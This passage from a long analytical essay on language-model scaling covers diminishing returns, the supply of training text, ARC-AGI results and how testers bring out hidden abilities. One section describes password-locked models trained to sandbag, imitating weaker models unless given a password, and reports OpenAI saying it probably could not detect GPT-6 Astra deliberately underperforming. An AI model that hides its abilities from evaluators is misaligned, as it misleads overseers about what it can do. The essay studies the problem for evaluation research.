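Prices don't stay constant, though. If the cost of a given amount of training fell by half every year, the $5.1 billion run would cost $100 million in under six years. The table also doesn't show how much each of its halvings would improve a model's abilities. A small drop in loss can come with a large gain in test scores, as it did between Gopher and Chinchilla.

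### Returns that were always going to diminish

In *The importance of diminishing returns*, published by Econlib in November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner compared a language model to an economics student. He wrote that a student who had absorbed ten good textbooks would probably not know even twice as much after reading a hundred. He connected this to a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's next large model, which became GPT-4.5, had fallen short of the company's hopes.

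Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and early believer in scaling, replied in the comments. Four years earlier, he had observed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 did not run into the diminishing returns many people expected. He told Sumner that "the returns have always diminished, right from the start", and that developers knew this in detail because they used the power laws to design their models. He wrote in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that the relevant sign of trouble would be results worse than those laws predict.

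Gwern thought the rumours about the new models did hint at something of that kind, but were too vague to show what had gone wrong. Training might have become unstable, or the models might have learned to predict text less well than they should. They might have predicted text as well as expected without improving on benchmarks, or improved on benchmarks without seeming more useful to anyone. Or developers might have scaled up too little. He thought compute had increased a hundredfold between earlier GPT generations, so a tenfold increase would naturally disappoint. The C4 formula is consistent with this, since ten times the compute reduces the reducible loss by 33% and a hundred times by 56%.

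Gwern's reply rebuts the claim that diminishing returns are a discovery, but it doesn't refute the claim about cost. Even if every model performed exactly as the curve predicted, the next improvement could at some point cost more than anyone wants to pay. Results worse than the curve predicted wouldn't prove that scaling had met a limit either, because a flawed training run can also produce them.

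### The supply of human text

The gains predicted by scaling laws depend on developers finding more data. Training compute C is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, this becomes C ≈ 0.3 · D², so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text.

In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and some reuse, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. A training run that balanced model size with 300 trillion tokens of data would take 2.7 · 10^28 FLOP, about 500 times as much as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. But Behemoth had already used a tenth of that much text, and developers who train small models on extra data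 will exhaust the supply sooner.

Earlier claims that developers had run out of training text were wrong. Gwern recalls that such claims were common between 2020 and 2022, when Common Crawl, the usual collection of web text, didn't include Twitter. Developers were training on a few million books, while he estimates that Google Books held closer to a few hundred million books' worth of text. They could also license newspaper archives, filter their data better, or get new text from models or paid writers.

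Paying people to write new training text would add little to the supply. At Gwern's suggested rate of $20 for a thousand good words, a billion dollars would buy 50 billion words, or roughly 67 billion tokens, which is about 0.2% of Behemoth's training data. Commissioned text might teach a model a particular skill, but it can't replace text from the web.

According to the C4 formula, a model of unlimited size trained on 300 trillion tokens would reach a loss of 1.88, barely above the floor of 1.87. Researchers fitted that formula to far smaller runs, so the figure is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, average loss will have little room left to fall by the time the text runs out. The shortage would then matter mainly if valuable abilities depend on the last 0.01 or so of reduction in loss.

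### Abilities far from the training data

That possibility worried the blogger nost (2021), whose *larger language models may disappoint you* breaks the case for scaling into four steps. The first is that more compute and data will keep lowering the loss. The second is that the loss could in principle reach its lowest possible value. The third is that a model that had learned every pattern in human text would have a large share of all human abilities, since it would have to continue a mathematics textbook or a debate between leading economists. The fourth is that models become smarter quickly enough along the way for this to matter in practice.

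He accepted the first three steps but doubted the last, suggesting that most of the abilities people care about might account for so little of the loss that researchers could hardly measure it. He thought scaling mainly "de-noised" what small models could already do, making their existing strengths more reliable without adding new ones. He predicted that future models would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of it. He no longer agreed with everything in the draft by the time he published it.

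Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, tested the related idea that seemingly emergent abilities come from in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the prompt, usually from solved examples. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic appeared with prompts that contained two solved examples, so the model may have become better at using examples without acquiring a separate ability to reason. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, could have a similar effect.

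The team therefore compared models with and without these two kinds of help. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, using models from 60 million to 175 billion parameters. Of the 14 tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, only two still looked emergent in untuned models without examples. The team attributed the results on one, about the grammar of nonsense words, to linguistic knowledge, and the results on the other, about Hindu mythology, to memory. They concluded that in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge together explain the supposed emergent abilities, and they found no evidence that reasoning had emerged.

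The experiments are useful, but the conclusion is too strong. In-context learning itself improves with scale, so a larger model that can do arithmetic from two examples still has a practical ability that a smaller one lacks. An untuned model given no examples may also fail because it misidentifies the task. As nost had argued, few-shot tests measure two skills together, identifying the task the writer means and doing it, and larger models get better at both.

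Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects on philosophical grounds that the debate over in-context learning misunderstands emergence, which he describes as a property of a whole system that nobody can derive from its separate neurons. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't help forecast what a larger model will do. Lu and colleagues' results give some support to the pretraining claim for models up to the size of GPT-3, but they don't test the architecture claim, which is about every kind of training.

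### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has been the main test of these claims since 2019. Each puzzle has a different rule for turning one coloured grid into another, and the official scores come from puzzles the organisers keep private, so memorised answers shouldn't help.

These scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, except those for GPT-4.5, which appear in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*:

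| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – | – |
| o3 (preview) | December 2024 | 75.7% or 87.5% | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 10% | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |

The low scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5 support the pretraining claim. They don't form a clean scaling curve, because OpenAI stopped disclosing the size of its models after GPT-3, and GPT-4o may not have been larger than GPT-4. A supporter of the threshold reading could also point out that the scores did rise, though slowly, from 0% to 5% to 10%.

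But size was probably not the main obstacle. In 2020 a program that searched through combinations of hand-written rules solved about 20% of the private puzzles. ARC Prize later gave awards to a 7-million-parameter model that solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and to a system that solved 20–34% with no pretraining. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that most of the puzzles need only one or two reasoning steps and are vulnerable to brute-force search. These results also show that a good ARC score doesn't require broad intelligence.

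#### The jump with o3

o3 made six attempts at each puzzle for the lower of its two scores and 1,024 for the higher. Chollet wrote that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced these results. He speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the puzzle.

This result supported the pretraining claim, since the improvement came from something other than a larger pretraining run, but it seriously weakened the architecture claim. o3 was still a language model producing text, whatever else OpenAI had added, and Chollet himself wrote that o3 fixed the fundamental limitation of such models. One reason for caution is that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

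The claim about cost still held, but in a new form. o3 used 172 times as much compute for its second score as for its first, and the share of puzzles it failed fell by roughly half. At prices ARC Prize later used, the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560, while a person would do one for about $5.

#### A harder version

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid format of ARC-AGI-1 but required more steps of reasoning. People took about five minutes per puzzle, up from 30 seconds. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score below 30%, and The Decoder reports that o3 barely reached 1–2%. The jump on ARC-AGI-1 had therefore not brought a general ability to handle new puzzles. Sixteen months later, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

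The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this progress came partly from developers training their models, perhaps unintentionally, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC code for colours, in which 3 means green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. A model can generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until few of the test puzzles are new to it. High scores would then fit Chollet's view that models depend on having seen something similar.

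Open competitors made rapid progress too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with a top score of 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an open language model and four modest graphics chips. Several copies of the model wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle, and another pass revised their answers. Frieder credits many design, inference and training choices, none of which was decisive alone. Such a system still has a language model at its centre, and nobody had to replace that model with a different kind of network, though LeCun's supporters could say that the whole system is more than a language model.

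#### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple games in March 2026. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. The foundation made the private games different from the public ones to prevent the kind of training it suspected on the earlier versions. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

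The scoring made these results look especially bad. A model's score on a level is the ratio of the human number of actions to its own, squared. Testers also stopped a model once it had used five times the human number, so a model that finished every level just within that limit would have scored only 4%.

The test software also affected scores, because it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped older moves as the record grew. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise its history.

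OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score as 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning. The widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two set-ups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a rise of 54.9 percentage points in two months.

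Astra is strong evidence against the architecture claim, at least for learning the rules of a new game. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said in March, before Astra's result, that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI).

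The claim about pretraining has not been refuted. The foundation wrote in spring 2026 that the latest base models did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both pretraining and reinforcement learning for the new model. Whether reinforcement learning should count as scaling is a separate dispute. The question of cost also remains open. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $340 each, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

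By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Some other models still scored near zero. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, scored 0.42%, despite scoring 89% on the older ARC-AGI-1. The best models do have the ability, but a model can do well on the older puzzles without it.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals. Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether models can invent new ideas. That test is reasonable, but a critic who moves the supposed limit to the next test whenever models pass one has the same problem as an optimist who keeps raising the threshold.

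### How other predicted limits have fared

LeCun's best-known specific prediction failed quickly. In a 2022 interview, he said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the following year, chatbots were answering questions about this correctly. Because the prediction was about what models could learn from text, these answers count against it even if, as his supporters can reply, answering a question about a table is different from understanding tables.

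The o3 results also count against his argument about compounding errors. In the cheaper o3 test, the model wrote 33.5 million tokens over 100 puzzles with six attempts each, or about 56,000 tokens per attempt. If every token had the same independent chance of ruining an attempt, and three quarters of attempts succeeded, that chance would be about one in 200,000. This figure is rough because the score combined several attempts. It seems more likely that the model could abandon a bad line of reasoning and start again, in which case most mistakes are not fatal and the formula doesn't apply.

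The 2021 prediction that language models would achieve little in abstract reasoning was wrong. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and Faisal notes that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. These models had extensive training beyond next-token prediction, so their success doesn't show that larger pretraining runs would have been enough.

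Marcus's record is mixed. In February 2025 he called GPT-5 "still a fantasy", and OpenAI released a model by that name six months later. He was right that a larger model would not eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. On OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, where lower is better, GPT-6 Astra still scored 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After Astra's release, the head of Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and Marcus replied that the Nvidia chief had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

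Sutskever's forecast that pretraining "as we know it" would end is the hardest to judge. New training methods drove much of the progress after 2024, as he expected. Pretraining itself has not ended, since OpenAI still names it among its large investments in Astra. The forecast may still be right if models now write much of the training text, but OpenAI has not published what data it used to train Astra.

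## Whether the ability was absent or only not brought out

A failed test shows that a model did not do something under certain conditions. Supporters of the artefact reading think the model may have had the ability all along, while supporters of the other three readings assume it was missing.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of problems. It *possesses* the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, a failed test can't prove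 that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt nobody has tried might bring it out.

### The ladder of elicitation

Testers can still try harder to bring out an ability, using methods that range roughly in effort from asking a plain question to extensive further training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared many of these methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They measured each method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method.

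| Rung | What testers do | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | State the task | – | – |
| Examples in the prompt | Show a few solved problems | 2× to over 26× | 5–50× per answer |
| Written reasoning | Ask for the steps before the answer | About 9× on several benchmarks, less on others | Up to 10× per answer |
| Many samples | Draw 100 solutions and let a trained checker choose | Over 26× on a mathematics benchmark | 200× per answer, plus 0.05% of training compute |
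| Tools | Train the model to use a calculator, search engine and so on | None to over 20× | 0.1% of training compute |
| Fine-tuning | Train on explanations written by a larger model | About 10× | 2.5% of training compute |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward answers that people prefer, after training on examples | None to over 3,900×, highest for following instructions | 0.3% of training compute |

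On the GSM8K word problems, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better with written reasoning than the 540-billion-parameter version did without it.

Most of the methods in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. The survey's figures came from the papers that had introduced each method, and researchers tend to test a new method on tasks that suit it. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the benefit of written reasoning with more recent models, it was smaller.

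A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, is that early reasoning models such as o1 gained about as much on three science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A new base model could therefore use ten times the compute of its predecessor and, with a plain prompt, only match a reasoning version of that predecessor. An observer might mistake this for a failure of scaling, when the difference is that only the older model had reasoning training. The most intensive methods of bringing out a model's abilities can also now take substantial compute. For GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

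Adding scaffolding or tools doesn't always raise a model's score. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that elaborate hand-designed scaffolding, such as search trees and separate planners, added little to capable coding agents and often made them worse. Whether tools help can also depend on earlier training. Preview versions of DeepSeek V4 did about equally well with and without a coding environment, but the final versions, which had comparable base models and much more training as coding agents, did clearly better with one. So when tools don't help a model that has never learned to use them, the tester has learned little about what the model could do.

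### Fine-tuning as a preview of larger models

If fine-tuning brings out an ability that prompting doesn't, it may also show how close a failing model is to succeeding without fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*.

They used OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including copies saved during training. They tested the models on four tasks: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (math word problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). With a few solved examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed at or near chance on all four tasks throughout its training. The two larger models rose above chance before their training ended.

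The team then fine-tuned the models on each task. Fine-tuned models also stayed near chance until their pretraining loss was low enough, but they began to improve at a higher loss, which weaker models could reach. More fine-tuning examples raised that threshold further. Models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss shifted by the same amount.

To make a forecast, Snell and colleagues treat the score as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to a turning point E, after which it rises in a straight line:

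score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the starting score and A is the slope. The turning point depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

They estimated k, α and C by fine-tuning only the 3-billion-parameter model on datasets of various sizes. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model should manage the task from a prompt alone, and checked this prediction against the larger models. They also repeated the process without the later copies of the small model to test how far ahead the method could predict.

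| Task | Error in the predicted loss | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3× ahead |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9× ahead |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3× ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9× ahead |

These results are good for tasks on which the small model's prompted scores show no trend to extrapolate, but they cover far less than the 1,000-fold range of OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4.

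The team leniently counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true turning point. An error of 0.1 at a loss of about 2.2 changes the compute required by a factor of roughly 4 to 8, by the C4 formula used earlier, so the error in a forecast that barely passed could be larger than the range it extrapolated over. The method is also fragile, since leaving out the last saved copy of the small model raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985.

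Snell and colleagues made one forecast that nobody has been able to check. All three Llama 2 models they tested, the largest with 70 billion parameters, failed almost every problem in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. After fine-tuning these models, the team predicted that a Llama 2 model would start solving the problems from a prompt alone, without fine-tuning, at about 325 billion parameters, and probably between 250 and 500 billion.

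They also found that a second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, rose above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, with both losses measured on the same C4 text. The method predicted this correctly. A model can therefore miss the threshold because of poor data as well as insufficient scale, which bears on the dispute between the threshold and setback readings.

Changing the model's parameters seems essential to the shift. On MMLU, giving five examples in the prompt instead of none hardly moved the turning point. Training a set of artificial tokens to put in front of the question hardly moved it either. But rank-1 LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes only the simplest possible change to each table of parameters, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning. The effect of such a small change suggests that the model already had much of what the task required. Snell and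 colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up the development of a new one.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning can reveal an ability by hiding one that a model certainly has. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to solve problems properly only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. The team then tried to recover the ability without the password.

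On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains much less information than a worked solution. Training on problems from one field usually unlocked performance in the others too, even when each field had its own password.

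Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised performance above Llama's own level but often left it well below the level of the hidden ability. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations but does need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, recovered most of the ability to write programs and explain faults in code. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked models produced too few correct solutions to reward.

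Natural obstacles may be harder to remove than these passwords. The researchers had trained the models to perform well on the tasks before locking them, which probably kept the ability unusually accessible. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new way to hide abilities and compared several ways to recover them. Fine-tuning again worked best, according to a summary of the paper. Examples in the prompt worked fairly well, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, was ineffective.

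A model may also underperform on purpose. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote in its system card (a safety report) for GPT-6 Astra that it would probably be unable to catch the model doing this covertly.

The password experiments show that fine-tuning is good at bringing out abilities a model already has. If a model still fails after training on several hundred good demonstrations, the ability is probably missing. But every model in these experiments already had the ability, so the experiments can't show how often a model that lacked it would succeed after fine-tuning.

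### Revealing or teaching

A model that knew nothing about a task could learn it from scratch with enough training, so success after fine-tuning may reflect the training data more than the original model's abilities. This may be true of some of the gains that Davidson and colleagues report, particularly those from explanations written by a larger model.

Outside help can improve a model's performance without changing its parameters. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work, which various models wrote for the small GPT-5.4-mini. Scaffolds that the small model wrote for itself helped somewhat, but those from stronger models helped much more. The techniques most closely associated with success built the structure of the task into the scaffold, much as a dictionary in the prompt would supply the translation. Part of the resulting ability therefore came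 from the stronger model.

The type of training alone doesn't show whether it brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent, especially if it keeps the model close to its starting point.

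Researchers have argued most about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after such training by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds.

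Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems, and that after training it always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 2 and the trained model solves 70. With more than about 60 attempts per problem, the base model is ahead, and with 200 it solves about 98. In this example, training has made the model far more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new.

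*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k counts right answers reached by faulty reasoning, which matters more when a model has hundreds of attempts. When the researchers also required the reasoning to be correct, training improved results at every value of k. The objection is fair, though better reasoning on problems the base model could already solve would still be a gain in reliability rather than a new ability.

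*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a clearer criterion. Training has extended a model's abilities if the model now solves problems that the original could not solve with the same large number of attempts. Standard reinforcement learning struggles to do this because a model gets no reward to learn from on problems it never solves. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also finds that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a base model can solve, and considers them unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in a model as weak as GPT-2.

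Researchers can also look for the ability inside the model. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied whether a model follows evidence in the prompt when it contradicts what the model has memorised. Before any fine-tuning, they identified a pattern in the model's internal activity linked to following the evidence. Subtracting this pattern from the fine-tuned models suppressed their gains, so the training evidently relied on something already present. But adding it to the original model, at a strength that caused no serious side effects, recovered only 35% of the gain from the most effective training method.

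### Limits and controls

The simplest way to avoid teaching a model the ability being tested is to limit the number of examples. One demonstration can't teach a model to program. But examples differ greatly in how much information they provide. The answer to a four-option question provides at most 2 bits, while a long worked solution may provide hundreds.

A limit on compute is easy to state but may not be strict enough. One per cent of a 10^25 FLOP training run is 10^23 FLOP, about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and a model can learn a great deal from that much training.

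A strict way to test whether a model already had an ability is to limit how many parameters training can change. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K by adjusting only 13 parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning under the same limit raised it only to 83%. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, which leaves hardly any room for a method of solving word problems. The model must already have had nearly everything it needed, though its starting score of 76% had already made that fairly clear. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern across many tasks and models. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands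 or tens of thousands recovered 95%.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information a model absorbs from its training data. They record the loss on each training example before the model learns from it, and add up how far these losses exceed the trained model's average loss on new examples:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_test)

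Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, L_test is the final loss on new examples, and EDL stands for excess description length. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. One reaches 0.5 bits after ten examples, so its EDL is about 15 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000, so its EDL is about 750 bits. The slower model took in 50 times as much information, which suggests that it was being taught the ability.

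Donoway and colleagues developed the measure with simplified mathematical examples. *Bits That Count* applies it to real language models and reports that bringing out knowledge a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach a comparable level. Controlled experiments linked the difference to what the models knew beforehand. A model may improve quickly at first just by learning the expected answer format, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself. A model that lacked the ability but learned it unusually fast could also have a low EDL.

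A smaller model given the same examples, training and tools can serve as a control. Suppose this treatment raises the larger model's score from 2% to 60%. If it also raises the smaller model's score from 2% to 55%, the treatment explains most of the gain. If the smaller model reaches only 5%, the gain also depended on something in the larger model. Snell and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and found that the same fine-tuning data raised some models above chance on MMLU and GSM8K, but not those with the highest pretraining loss.

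The control doesn't show whether the larger model already had the ability or was only better prepared to learn it. This difference matters a good deal to someone who predicted that the new model would do the task when asked, but it may not matter to someone who wants to know whether scale helped at all, because either would be a benefit that didn't show up with the plain prompt.

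## GPT-4.5: one disappointing model and the readings it received

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is probably the best-known large model to fall short of predictions. OpenAI had worked on it for about two years and charged 30 times as much for its input as for GPT-4o's, yet many users could hardly tell the two apart. Commentators offered several incompatible explanations but had little evidence for choosing between them until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published previously private loss figures.

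### From Orion to GPT-4.5

OpenAI's staff called the model Orion during development. In October 2024, The Verge reported that an OpenAI executive had described Orion as potentially up to 100 times more powerful than GPT-4. Nobody defined "powerful", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the report as fake news. Most outsiders had no figure in mind but expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

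In November, The Information reported that Orion had matched GPT-4 after a fifth of its training but ended up improving on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some of OpenAI's researchers thought it might be no better than earlier models at coding. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Orion had struggled with coding questions unlike those in its training data. Altman answered on X that "there is no wall".

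That December, The Wall Street Journal described a troubled project. Partway through a large training run, researchers found that their data was less varied than they had thought. Starting again would have cost too much, so they looked for more varied text while the run continued. The newspaper put the computing cost of a six-month run at around half a billion dollars.

It also treated Orion as the future GPT-5. In February 2025, Altman announced that Orion would be GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's last model without a chain of thought. If OpenAI had meant Orion to be GPT-5, it lowered the standard for the model by giving it a lower number after seeing the results.

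### What the model could do

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February and called it its largest and best model for chat. These are some of the scores it published, with GPT-4o and the small reasoning model o3-mini for comparison:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
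| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table, by the widest margins in competition mathematics and short factual questions. But o3-mini did much better at mathematics and fixing bugs, and GPT-4.5's input cost 68 times as much as o3-mini's.

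GPT-4.5's lead looks larger compared with the original GPT-4, the model it had to surpass when the project began. In 2024, Anthropic had reported a GPQA score of 35.7% for GPT-4, half of GPT-4.5's score. But by February 2025, most people were used to GPT-4o, which had already made up half of that difference.

People's preferences were less clear than the benchmark scores. In OpenAI's own comparisons, testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o for 57% of everyday questions and 63% of professional ones. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, posted five pairs of answers on X without saying which model wrote which, and asked readers to vote. They preferred the older model's answer in four of the five pairs.

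OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that GPT-4.5 was "a giant, expensive model" that would not crush benchmarks, though he said talking to it felt like talking to a thoughtful person. OpenAI wrote in the first version of the system card that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, but soon removed the sentence. In April, the company told developers it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API that summer because the new GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many tasks at much lower cost.

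### What people made of it at the time

Gary Marcus called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger" and saw it as confirmation of his argument, described above, that scaling had stopped paying off.

Karpathy thought the model was about as good as it should have been. He said that each increase of 0.5 in OpenAI's version numbers stood for roughly ten times more pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 seemed to him a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. When he first compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, he had also found it hard to think of prompts that clearly showed the difference. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, took a similar view and told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model showed scaling could continue.

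Karpathy's reader poll was a problem for this view. Gains too subtle for most readers to notice in a short exchange may still matter in long or specialised work, but someone has to show that they do. The increase of 24 percentage points on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, is better evidence because it is large.

Many people, including Altman and Karpathy, also pointed out that GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training. OpenAI described pretraining and reasoning as complementary and expected models like GPT-4.5 to be a stronger foundation for later reasoning models. On this reading, OpenAI had built a better base model just as the rest of the field stopped seeing models without a chain of thought as the best available.

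In a video OpenAI published in April 2025, some of the people who trained GPT-4.5 said they had set out to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, in terms of effective compute, and had succeeded. Effective compute counts improvements in method as well as additional operations. They also described a rare bug in PyTorch, the software library they used, which had caused several apparently unrelated faults until they found it during the run.

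Daniel Selsam, one of the researchers, said that the best text for measuring progress was OpenAI's own code, which is private and therefore unlikely to be in the training data. He said his colleagues joked that a model is its loss on that code. People outside the company could not see that loss, so they could not check the claim that the run had met its target.

### The figures OpenAI and Anthropic published

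On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released such numbers for 13 of its models. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on safety limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods use an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text.

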